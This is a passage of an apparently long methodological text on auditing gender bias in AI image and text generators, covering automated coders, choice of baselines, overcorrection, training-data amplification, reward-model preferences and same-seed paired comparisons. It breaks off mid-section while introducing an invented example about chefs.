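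Non-binary people don't share a particular look, so a coder who labels a character "non-binary-appearing" is recording androgyny. "Androgynous-appearing" would be a more accurate label. When the prompt asks for a non-binary person, the researcher should record that request separately from what the coder sees.

### Software that measures faces

The simplest automated coders only measure features. Weinmann and colleagues, for example, used OpenFace to measure head tilt and face size. At first it couldn't detect the face properly in 28 images, all from Midjourney, so the researchers adjusted those images until it could. They also measured 30 random images by hand, and the correlation between the manual and OpenFace measurements of head tilt was 0.99.

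This is a strong result, but a high correlation doesn't rule out errors that differ between women and men, the kind that matter most in a gender study. If the software added two degrees to every woman's head tilt and nothing to any man's, the correlation with hand measurements would still be about 0.99, given how much head tilt varied in the study. Yet the error would account for nearly all of the 2.1-degree gap between women and men. Nothing indicates that OpenFace makes this error, and the researchers describe the two sets of tilt measurements as equal. Still, a validation should report the average error for women and men separately.

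### Gender classifiers and unhappy women

Classifiers that label a face as female or male make this kind of uneven error. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tested three widely used ones on 26,400 generated faces, half from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half from 3.5 Medium. The prompts named a race, a gender and usually a trait, such as "happy" or "unintelligent". The researchers cropped each image to the face and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

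These are the results for the newer model:

| Classifier | Men, no trait | Women, no trait | "Unhappy" women |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 89.8% | 83.0% | 12.3% |
| DeepFace | 100% | 76.5% | 9.7% |
| FairFace | 100% | 99.8% | At least 88.7% |

InsightFace labelled only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women as women, while accuracy for men was at least 72.5% for every classifier and trait.

Using the prompt as the correct answer is convenient but risky, because the image may not match the prompt. If an "unhappy woman" looks like a man to most people, a classifier that labels the image "man" is accurate. FairFace's results suggest this isn't the main explanation, since it labelled most of these women as women and almost never labelled a man as a woman. Having people code a few hundred of the faces would be a better test.

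These errors can make an image model look biased when it isn't. If a model draws 50 women and 50 men from prompts that name no trait, DeepFace will report about 38 women and 62 men. The errors also distort findings about how women are drawn. Stable Diffusion 3.5 tended to draw "unhappy" women as older, less groomed and without make-up, and two of the classifiers mostly labelled these women as men. An audit that used either classifier to find the women and then counted make-up would miss many of the women without it.

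### Giving the codebook to a language model

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can apply a written codebook much as a person would. AlDahoul and colleagues had GPT-4 Vision code about 100,000 film posters for posture, which parts of the body were visible, and how women and men were portrayed. They searched its descriptions for words such as "seductive", "demure" and "commanding" to classify portrayals as sensual, submissive or dominant. Three people then checked the results:

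| | Posture | Body parts | Portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 compared with the coders' majority (kappa) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Coders compared with each other (alpha) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The body-parts column can't be right if both figures describe the same comparison. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be higher than the raw agreement, but the reported kappa is 0.85 and the raw agreement is 0.811. The kappas for posture and body parts may have been swapped, since switching them would make both columns possible. The portrayal figures are consistent.

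GPT-4's descriptions may also contain a gender bias that overall accuracy can't reveal. The prompt asked separately how the females and the males were portrayed, so the model had identified each person's gender before choosing its words. If it called a woman "alluring" and a man "confident" in the same pose, it would exaggerate the difference between how the posters portray women and men. Women accounted for 99.7% of the sensual portrayals and men for 93.2% of the dominant ones. Much of that gap probably exists in the posters themselves, but this bias would widen it.

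The Padua thesis used a more detailed codebook, adapted from the scale for *Rolling Stone* covers. Gorni Silvestrini gave it to Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, to code sexualisation in 17,889 TikTok videos from Italy, the United States and South Korea. Two psychologists separately coded 50 of the videos, then agreed on a final answer for each to serve as the standard.

The thesis measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises errors in proportion to the square of their size. On the clothing scale from 0 to 5, an error of one point therefore counts 1/25 as much as confusing full clothing with nudity.

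| Code | Before improving the prompt | Final version | Human coders of magazine covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.891 |
| Pose | 0.318 | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| Touch | 0.361 | 0.626 | 0.726 |

The final scores are probably too optimistic, because the thesis used the same 50 videos to choose the settings, improve the prompt and test the result. Some of the improvement may be specific to those videos, so a fair test would need new ones. The human scores come from the earlier study of magazine covers, so they don't show how well people agree about moving images.

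The thesis still helps show which codes are hard to automate. It dropped seven of the ten original codes, partly because the model couldn't apply some of them reliably. Scores for touch improved with sharper images, and scores for touch and pose improved with more frames per video. The thesis also cites a study of videos about depression, in which models scored about 0.9 for visible facts such as whether someone was crying but only about 0.3 for the emotional tone of a scene. A model is therefore likely to be better at coding "wearing a swimsuit" than "looks submissive".

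Newer models can match human coders on some text tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, on one set of texts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original annotators at an average alpha of about 0.44. The annotators often disagreed with each other too, with an alpha of 0.45. This is a good reason to use a model for speed, but using one doesn't make a vague code clearer.

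### A model judging a model

Image generators and the models used to code their pictures learn from similar collections of captioned images, so they may have learned the same stereotypes. If a generator draws a nurse in a mask and surgical cap, with no clear sign of gender, a coder that associates nurses with women will probably label the figure a woman, and the audit will overstate the imbalance in the pictures. Shared stereotypes can also hide real differences. For example, a coder that associates tilted heads with women may record the tilt only in men, so the audit could miss that the generator draws women with tilted heads more often.

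The system that generates the characters and the one that codes them sometimes share parts. Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with text encoders from the CLIP family, and researchers also use CLIP to code images. For example, they may check whether CLIP places a portrait closer to the phrase "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man". CLIP links professional women to sexual descriptions more strongly than it links professional men to them, so using it to code sexualisation could produce a gender gap even when the characters wear identical clothes.

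Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who work separately. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models with similar designs or sizes tended to agree more with each other. Overall, though, the models agreed with each other less than human coders did, so shared training doesn't guarantee that models will give the same answers. The study used written descriptions of rituals, and the pattern may differ for images.

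### Checking the machine coders

Hiding the character's gender from the model that does the coding can reduce the circularity. A first model describes the picture without gendered words, and a second model applies the codebook to the description. This keeps the second model from coding a pose as submissive just because the picture shows a woman. But a description that mentions a floral dress still reveals the gender, and the gender visible in the picture can still affect whether the first model describes the character as "poised" or "commanding".

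Researchers can also repeat the analysis with an unrelated model. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* used both CLIP and ArcFace, a face-recognition model, to measure whether faces from prompts that named no trait were more similar to faces from "attractive" prompts or "unattractive" ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, women's faces were closer to the attractive ones under both models. Men's faces showed no such shift under CLIP, but White and Black men's faces showed a small one under ArcFace. The agreement between the two models makes the result for women more credible, but the claim that only women are beautified fits the CLIP results and not the ArcFace ones.

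Another option is a pose estimator, which locates joints such as the shoulders, hips and wrists. From these, a researcher can calculate how far a body leans or whether a hand touches the face. The software doesn't need the character's gender as an input, and its measurements are easy to check by hand. However, someone still has to decide whether a ten-degree lean is meaningful, and the software can fail on distorted hands or stylised figures. If it fails more often for one gender, discarding those images will bias the comparison.

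The most dependable check is to have people code a random subsample. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) warns that even accurate machine labels can bias later statistical analysis, and points to methods that use human-coded subsamples to correct the bias.

In an invented example, a model codes 5,000 generated women and 5,000 generated men for sexualisation. People then code a random 300 of each without seeing the model's answers:

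| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate, all 5,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Model's rate, subsample of 300 | 21% | 10% |
| Human rate, same subsample | 16% | 12% |
| Correction | −5 points | +2 points |
| Corrected rate | 15% | 12% |

The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. The model could have agreed with the human coders on 95% of the 600 images and still produced the larger gap, because its errors mostly overestimated the figure for women and underestimated it for men. If the images are independent, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about four points, so the researcher couldn't be sure there was any gap. The 600 human-coded images alone would give a wider margin of five to six points, so the model's labels still add some information.

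The subsample has to be random, because a researcher who checks only the doubtful cases can't estimate the overall error. It also needs enough images of each gender and from each image model, since a coding model that works well on DALL-E's portraits may fail on Midjourney's. The correction only brings the coding model's counts into line with what the human coders would have recorded. If those coders tend to see a woman's bare shoulders as more sexual than a man's, the corrected figures will include that bias.

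## Compared with what: parity, the workforce, public belief or human-made media

Even if the coders agree and the software makes no errors, finding that women are 30% of the doctors a model draws doesn't by itself show that the model is biased. The researcher has to compare that figure with something, and her verdict will depend on what she chooses.

### Thirty women among a hundred doctors

The simplest baseline is parity. The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative uses it for films because women are half the population and buy half the cinema tickets. By that standard, the model generates far too few women.

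Labour statistics provide a different baseline, which varies by country and year. Women were 35.2% of active American physicians in 2017, according to *The Reality of Medical Reality Television*. *Estimation of physician supply by specialty* puts the share in Japan at 17.2% in 2006.

She could also ask people who usually does the job, or count the doctors in films. Healio's *Lack of women as lead physician characters in US movies* (2023) reports that women were 16.6% of the physicians in American films of the 1990s and 20.8% in those of 2010 to 2020. In this table, the belief figure is invented:

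| Baseline | Women among doctors | A model that draws 30% women has |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 20 points too few |
| American workforce, 2017 | 35.2% | 5 points too few |
| Survey of beliefs (invented) | 25% | 5 points too many |
| American films, 2010–2020 | 20.8% | 9 points too many |
| Japanese workforce, 2006 | 17.2% | 13 points too many |

If the 30% comes from 100 independent images, the margin of error is about nine points, so she can't be sure that the model's share of women is below the American workforce's 35.2%. The right baseline also depends on the prompt. More than half of American medical students are women, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Study finds movies underrepresent women in the role of physicians*, so the workforce figure would be the wrong baseline for "a young doctor". She should choose the baseline before she sees the count, or she may pick the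 one that gives the result she expected.

### Asking models a question, then asking for a script

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compared language models with public belief, and then with film and television. They surveyed 695 people: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents rated who most often performs each of 12 occupations and 10 household activities in their country, on a scale from "almost always men" (−2) to "almost always women" (+2).

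The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements, so the respondents were probably younger, more urban and better educated than their compatriots. In America, their beliefs about occupations still matched labour statistics closely, with a correlation of 0.95, but in India the correlation was only 0.42. The mismatch was concentrated in informal work, such as subsistence farming, where official surveys tend to miss women. For this kind of work, a survey of beliefs may be more accurate than official statistics about who does it.

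Kazemi and colleagues then gave eight models two tasks. The first was to answer the survey question directly. The models' answers followed local beliefs fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The second was to produce a piece of media, such as a script for a short video "featuring an American person working as a medical doctor". The researchers scored a male protagonist as −2 and a female one as +2.

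Switching from the question to the script moved the average score 0.72 points towards men. The scale spans four points, so this is roughly an 18-percentage-point rise in the share of men. Six of the eight models moved significantly in that direction. Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, also moved towards men, but not significantly. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model trained on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, moved slightly towards women.

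Across the five general-purpose models, men made up 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the media they generated. Kazemi and colleagues compare this with about 75% in studies of film and television. They warn that the 44% depends on an assumption they made to convert answers such as "most often men" into percentages.

The average hides a mixed pattern. These figures apply the same conversion to the published scores for all eight models:

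| Role | Men, in direct answers | Men, in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Subsistence farmer | 47% | 83% |
| Shopping for groceries | 11% | 50% |
| Educating children | 15% | 52% |
| Medical doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

Cooks and farmers became heavily male, which looks like a male default, though the figure for cooks needs extra caution because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". But grocery shoppers went from mostly women to an even split, and doctors and legislators became less male. A script in which men do half the shopping matches a baseline of parity but has too many men if the baseline is public belief.

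### Where the shift is largest

The move towards men was much larger in some local languages than in English:

| Country and prompt language | Men, in direct answers | Men, in generated media | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% | −0.64 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% | −0.39 (not significant) |
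| United States, English | 41% | 51% | −0.44 |
| India, Kenya and Nigeria, English | 43–47% | 51% | −0.23 to −0.37 (not significant) |

An English-only audit would have found media close to parity and missed the Hindi result, which is a strong reason to test models in the languages people use with them.

The reasons the languages differ are less clear. The published Hindi example uses masculine verb forms because the Hindi word for "person" is grammatically masculine, and these forms may encourage a male protagonist. The Hausa example specifies several Nigerians working as doctors, while the others specify one, which may have produced more group stories and a more neutral score. Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so software has to infer the protagonist's gender from names and other clues. The people who checked the software read English translations, which may have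 added a "he" that wasn't in the original.

The researchers also tried adding instructions to correct the skew. Telling the models "Do not default to a male protagonist" and asking them for balanced representation each pushed seven of the eight too far towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.09 with the first instruction and −0.22 with the second. Asking the models to match each country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results.

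The fall in correlation is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because Kazemi and colleagues judged an instruction to aim for parity by how well the output matched public belief. If a model followed that instruction perfectly, half the characters in every role would be women, and its output would not correlate with any survey.

### A character with no gender scores zero

Some scripts had no single protagonist, or never revealed the protagonist's gender. Kazemi and colleagues scored these scripts as 0, the same as the direct answer "equally". But the answer "equally" is a claim about women and men, unlike a script about an unnamed doctor.

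Suppose a model writes 100 scripts, of which 40 have a male protagonist, 10 have a female one and 50 reveal no gender:

- With the 50 scored as zero, the average is (−80 + 20) ÷ 100 = −0.6, which converts to 65% men.
- With the 50 left out, it is (−80 + 20) ÷ 50 = −1.2, or 80% men.

The researchers chose zero so that models which often avoid gender wouldn't look more male than they are. That is a fair reason, and the choice makes their main result more cautious. But it also pulls every role towards the middle, so some of the doctors' apparent move towards women could come from doctors with no gender. It also affected how biased the animal stories looked.

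As a check, they removed 1,444 responses that had no usable single protagonist, and the shift barely changed, from −0.719 to −0.736. This offers limited reassurance, because the 1,444 are only about 4% of the data, whereas two people who read a sample of 160 responses both named a specific gender in only 71. Either many ungendered protagonists stayed in as zeros, or the software assigned genders where readers saw none. Publishing three shares for each role (men, women and no gender) would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

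A direct answer could score −1, but a protagonist could score only −2, 0 or +2. In a second check, the researchers therefore reduced the direct answers to the same three values. This shrank the shift to −0.54, which was only marginally significant on the strictest test. The shift towards men is probably real, but its size depends on the scoring.

### Matching a generated sample to films

The 75% that Kazemi and colleagues use for film and television comes from a review published in 2020. Recent American films are less male than that, although the figure depends on who counts as a character:

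| Count | Girls and women |
|---|---|
| Speaking characters, top films of 2025 (Annenberg) | 33.6% |
| Speaking characters, top films of 2025 (Center) | 38% |
| Major characters, same films (Center) | 36% |
| All characters, family films of 2023 (Geena Davis Institute) | 37.8% |
| Leads, family films of 2023 (Geena Davis Institute) | 35.3% |

The first row comes from TheWrap and the next two from the Center for the Study of Women in Television and Film. The last two come from the Geena Davis Institute's *GDI Film Study 2024* (2024), which coded 2,212 characters in 82 films, including films made for streaming.

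A script with one protagonist should be compared with film leads, because a count of all speaking characters includes minor roles. In the Center's sample for 2025, 53% of films had a sole male protagonist, 29% had a sole female one and 18% had an ensemble. Without the ensembles, men are 65% of protagonists, almost the same as the 66% in the models' media. By this comparison, the models' media looks about as male as Hollywood's, rather than less male. The comparison is still loose because the 66% combines several countries and languages and includes household tasks that few films are about.

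The year chosen for comparison matters almost as much. The share of films with a sole female protagonist fell from 42% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. The USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Hollywood moves from leading to falling behind on gender equality* reports that the number of top films with a girl or woman as lead or co-lead fell from 55 to 39 over the same period. A model that gave women 35% of its leading roles would be behind the films of 2024 but ahead of those of 2025, so an average over several years is a safer baseline.

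Genre can also affect the comparison. Women had 38.7% of speaking roles in the comedies of 2025 but 28.6% in animation. To compare a model's characters with those in the films the Geena Davis Institute analyzed, a researcher could request plots in the same proportions (18 animated films, 16 dramas, 15 action films and so on) without specifying the cast, and have coders apply the Institute's definition of a lead.

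For occupations, the two percentages also need the same denominator. In the Institute's sample, 16.9% of female characters with a job worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 10.8% of male characters with a job. But the films had many more men with jobs, so women were only about 45% of the characters in these fields, calculated from the published figures. An auditor who prompts a model for "a scientist" and counts the women should compare her result with a share like the 45%.

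Even then, the baseline depends on which human-made media are counted. In the older counts that Kazemi and colleagues collected, women were 29.6% of doctors on American prime-time television, 21.9% in family films and 15.7% in a group of films from several countries.

### More women, described in much the same way

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found that women were overrepresented in generated text, contrary to the early worry that too few generated characters would be women. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without specifying a gender, and inferred gender by counting pronouns and titles such as "Ms."

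On average, women outnumbered men and exceeded their share of the American workforce, even in most male-dominated occupations. The newer models wrote about women more often than GPT-3.5 did, except among plumbers, carpenters and other manual workers, where the share of women changed little.

Mickel and colleagues infer that developers had adjusted who appears. They also suspect that the adjustment was meant to add women rather than to balance the genders, because the share of women rose in female-dominated occupations too. This is overcorrection, meaning a change that goes past its target, although nobody outside the companies knows what the target was. A similar but equally unproven explanation applies to the surplus of women that image models drew for "person".

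*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) identifies jobs in which most real workers are men but the base model, the version before fine-tuning, defaults to a woman. For those jobs, at least some of the surplus of women seems to predate any correction made during fine-tuning.

For each occupation, Mickel and colleagues then identified the words, excluding pronouns, that were significantly more common in biographies of one gender. Words about care, empathy and appearance were typical of women in more occupations than they were of men. Yoga was associated with women and other sports with men. Words about family were more typical of men, contrary to the usual stereotype.

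They also generated biographies of "a woman" or "a man" in each job. When a model wrote about a woman without being asked to, its distinctive words resembled those it used when asked for one, more so in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. The share of women and the wording had changed separately, so only counting women would have made the newer model look better. Both models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

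Two other audits found a similar surplus of women. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared generated personas in 41 occupations with labour statistics and found women modestly over-represented, most of all among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), all ten language models wrote fewer men than either the workforce or people's stereotypes would predict. Women were the characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of the 106 occupations, while men were for five.

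That second study measures overall bias by subtracting the baseline share of men from the model's share for each occupation, then averaging the differences. The average shows whether a model writes too many women or men overall, but it can miss stereotyping. If a model makes every character female in a job that is 80% female, and every character male in a job that is 80% male, the two errors cancel and the average is zero.

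A model can also overrepresent women while ranking jobs correctly by their share of women. Suppose women are 90% of nurses, 50% of editors and 10% of mechanics in the workforce, but 98%, 75% and 30% of the characters a model writes in those jobs. The order is the same, but the model's shares are about 18 percentage points too high on average. A good report gives the average difference, the average size of the differences regardless of direction, and the correlation with the baseline.

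These results seem to conflict with the male skew that Kazemi and colleagues found. Part of the explanation is that they measured the skew as a change from each model's own direct answers, which leaned towards women. Their English-language media were still close to parity. They also included household roles and local languages, and named a nationality in every prompt.

### Accuracy and visibility

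In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German wartime uniform, and of people who appeared Black, Asian or Indigenous as American Founding Fathers. Google apologised. Mickel and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because a correction changed who appears in the pictures without taking context into account.

People who value accuracy want depictions of a group to resemble the real group. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* accepts that overrepresenting women may challenge stereotypes, but warns that it may also misrepresent the workforce. Someone who sees mostly women among generated engineers could conclude that engineering no longer has a shortage of women. Accuracy can also be a reason to show more women. The researchers who counted doctors in films criticise Hollywood for showing a much smaller share of women than medicine has.

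Those who want visibility care about what viewers come to think is possible for them. The Geena Davis Institute's motto is "If they can see it, they can be it." The Institute argues that children learn much of what they know about the world from films, and that not seeing characters like themselves is especially harmful while they are forming their identities. It also regards visibility as realistic, since it wants media to "mirror the world they live in". By that world it means the whole population, half of which is female, rather than the staff of one profession.

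Accuracy should come first in a picture of historical soldiers, because the user has asked about particular people. The priority is much less clear for a picture of "a doctor". A single picture of a woman doctor is accurate in any country that has women doctors, and only a large set of pictures can show too many or too few women. A developer who sets the proportion of women has to choose a baseline. Kazemi and colleagues note that matching local beliefs preserves patterns people may be trying to change, while a balanced target "imposes its developers' values". They leave the choice to policymakers, the organisations that use the models and the communities affected.

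### Does a model exaggerate its training data?

Researchers often say that a model amplifies bias, meaning that its output is more skewed than some baseline. In their 2023 study of DALL-E 2, Sun and colleagues used two baselines, American census figures and Google Images. Compared with the workforce in the census, DALL-E 2 drew too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones. Its skew was also stronger than that of Google Images, so someone who switched from searching for pictures to generating them would have seen more stereotyped ones.

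Neither comparison shows whether the model exaggerated what it had learned, which requires the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could check this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 because the images and captions used to train them were public. They studied 62 occupations, with 500 generated images for each of four prompts, and used this measure:

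amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance from 50% counts. In the paper's example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generates. These shares are 25 and 40 points from 50%, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But the prompts left gender out, while people who write captions tend to mention it when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender but only 10% of those whose captions didn't, the same share as in the generated images. Compared with training images whose captions also left gender out, then, the model did not amplify the imbalance among engineers.

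Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, choosing training captions that were progressively more like the prompts. These are the averages for version 1.4:

| Training captions used | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt and without gender words | 4.35 |

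Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification varied by prompt, from 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the job to 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of" them. Amplification was minimal when the researchers used the training captions as prompts.

The study has two limits. Its measure treats a change from 60% women to 40% as no change because both are ten points from parity. The researchers therefore excluded occupations whose majority switched gender. They also coded gender in both sets of images with CLIP, which shares a part with Stable Diffusion.

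The argument convincingly explains why the generated images were more skewed than the training data as a whole, but most users would still have seen that skew, because few write prompts that resemble web captions. Someone who typed only "engineer" would have received about nine men for every woman, even though women made up a quarter of the engineers in the model's training images.

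## Tracing a stereotype to its source when there is no studio

Researchers can look for the origin of a stereotype by comparing a model's pictures with its training data. Film researchers have more often looked at the people who made the film.

### Explaining a film by its makers

In the top films of 2022, girls and women had a share of speaking roles about 11 percentage points higher when a woman directed. But films directed by women also tend to have more women in other jobs. KPBS (2026) reports that on the top films of 2025, women were 71% of the writers when at least one director was a woman, compared with 11% when all the directors were men. Women were also 28% of the editors compared with 19%, and 22% of the cinematographers compared with 5%. The additional female characters might therefore come from the writers rather than the director.

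Changes over time don't settle the matter either. According to TheWrap's *Female Directors See 'Complete Reversal' of Progress*, women fell from 13.4% of the directors of the 100 top films in 2024 to 8.1% in 2025. Women's share of speaking roles was 33.6% in both years. This is very weak evidence that directors make no difference. If a woman director adds 11 points to a film's share, about five fewer such films in a hundred would lower the overall share by only 0.6 points, and that share has recently moved by two or three points from one year to the next.

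Researchers can also ask the people who make films. For one study of family films, the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative interviewed 108 industry leaders about the reasons for the gender imbalance. Their answers may be self-serving, but these leaders have made decisions about films and can explain them.

Neither approach transfers well to a model. The staff at an AI company chose data, raters and settings, and each choice affected millions of pictures at once, but nobody there decided that a particular generated chef should smile at the camera. A researcher could count the women on the staff, but she would have only one staff and one model to study, whereas film researchers can compare a hundred films with different directors every year.

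### Five places to look

Suppose a model draws women chefs posing and men chefs cooking. The difference could come from any of these sources, or several together:

- **Training images and captions.** The photographs of women chefs on the web may be mostly portraits.
- **Later tuning.** After the main training, developers often adjust a model towards pictures that people prefer, and people may prefer women who smile at them.
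- **Hidden prompt rewriting.** A language model may turn "a woman chef" into "a friendly woman chef in a spotless white jacket" before the image generator starts.
- **The sampling process.** The steps that turn noise into a picture have settings of their own, including how strongly each step follows the prompt.
- **The user's words.** The user may have asked for a "beautiful" chef.

Comparing finished models rarely separates these sources. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade generated only male chief executives, while 78% of the chief executives generated by OpenAI's model were women. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its data or design to explain the difference.

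Comparing successive versions of one model has the same problem. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men were 77.0% of the people in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. Prompt wording also affected the results more in the newest version than in the oldest. But the developers changed both the training and the architecture between versions, so the figures can't show which change mattered. The percentages may also be too high, because Gupta and Brown coded gender with DeepFace, which mistook many generated women for men in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. In their own check, one author alone coded 50 images, and DeepFace's labels matched on 48.

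### What the training data predict

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on training data. Software found and labelled almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. It labelled about 42% of them as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

For each of several thousand words, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers calculated how often the pictures captioned with that word showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw "a picture of a sailor" and so on, 100 times per word. Words with a higher share of women in the captioned pictures usually produced a higher share in the generated ones. The correlation was 0.80, so a straight line through the data explained about 64% of the variation between words.

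That 64% means that the training pictures are a good guide to which words will produce more women than others. It doesn't mean that the data caused 64% of the skew for sailors and the model added the rest. The remaining variation could come from the model, from indirect associations in the data, or from the mismatch between LAION-400M and the larger collection that supplied these models' training images. The study covers only who appears, and nobody has yet done the same analysis for whether women in the training pictures are working or posing.

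### What people prefer

To tune an image model, developers often show people pairs of pictures, ask which is better, and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the answers. They then adjust the image model so that the reward model gives its pictures higher scores.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested the first step. They asked 47 people to rank faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even when comparing two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better picture. The researchers then edited faces and scored them with five reward models. In four of the five, attractiveness was the attribute most closely linked to a high score. Generating images to score higher with these reward models made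 the faces younger and more feminine.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) disputes the idea that such programs favour particular groups, arguing that they penalise any change to the original pixels, whoever is in the picture. This is a good reason to distrust tests that edit photographs in only one direction. The objection is weaker against Mannering and colleagues, who both increased and decreased each attribute, because an equal penalty in both directions wouldn't produce a link with attractiveness.

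Reward models can also affect sexualisation. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the image models unchanged and searched for starting noise that would produce high-scoring pictures. When they used PickScore, a popular reward model, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This shows what PickScore rewards, but a model tuned on the same scores might change less.

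The clearest evidence on the effect of tuning comes from video models. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared two tuned video models with the untuned models they were built on, using prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. The published scores work out to an increase from 74% to 76% men for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. These increases are small, but a second experiment gave a stronger result. The researchers tuned one video model with several reward models, and the gender balance of the videos shifted depending on whether the reward model preferred men or women. Since the starting model was the same each time, the choice of reward model is the likely cause.

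### The same scene with one word changed

With an open image model, a researcher can change only "man" to "woman" in the prompt and keep the same version, settings and seed. Any difference between the two pictures is then an effect of that word. By contrast, a film remade with a woman in the lead would also differ in cast, budget and year.

One such pair proves little, because the seed fixes only the starting noise. Changing the word can alter the whole scene, and may alter it differently with another seed, so the evidence comes from averaging over many pairs.

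Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) used this design early, in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*. They took about 73,000 captions and sentences and wrote three versions of each, using "person", "woman" or "man". For jobs, they used the job title alone or put "female" or "male" before it. They ran all three versions from the same seed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. These models are now outdated, but two of the findings explain why later researchers studied more than faces.

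The "person" pictures were consistently more like the "man" pictures than the "woman" pictures. The numbers the model converts each prompt into before drawing showed the same pattern, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates at that stage. This is plausible but not proved, because finding the same pattern at two stages doesn't show that one caused the other. If "person" usually produces a man, the picture will resemble the "man" picture for that reason alone.

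Second, objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for women and men, but objects the prompt didn't mention appeared more often for one gender than the other. In one set of pictures from version 2.0, 91% of the baseball teams that the software detected were in pictures generated from prompts about men, compared with 31% of the children and 22% of the salads.

### The POSE audit

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) combined same-seed pairs with a nearly full codebook. The study covered four open generators (Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ) and 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%). For each occupation and generator, the researchers made 50 pairs from prompts such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as a chef" and the same sentence with "man". They also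 made 50 pairs with no job in the prompt.

Earlier audits chose their cues in advance, such as smiles or ties. Here a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, described each picture under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects. It was instructed to write "the person" and never to infer gender, age, attractiveness, competence or warmth. These instructions reduce gender bias in the descriptions but don't rule it out, because Gemini could still see who was in the picture.

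Software grouped similar phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per generator, such as "holding a tool". The researchers fixed this list before comparing women with men. Otherwise, they could have kept only the concepts with large gaps, and the audit would have found bias in almost any set of pictures. Gemini then labeled every picture yes or no for each concept.

The concepts fall into three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Counts as bias? |
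|---|---|---|
| Structure | Activity, gaze, body position, framing, objects | Yes |
| Presentation | Expression, clothing, jewellery | Yes |
| Marking | Hair length, facial hair, cosmetics | No |

The last row classifies long hair and make-up as the model following the prompt, which is one side of the dispute over adornment.

### Subtracting the portrait from the chef

For each concept, the audit first calculates a paired gap:

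paired gap = % of women's pictures with the cue − % of men's pictures with the cue

This mixes two things, how the model draws women in general and how it draws women in this job. To separate them, the researchers subtract the gap found when the prompt names no job, a method called difference-in-differences:

role-specific gap = paired gap with the job − paired gap without it

Here is an invented example for chefs:

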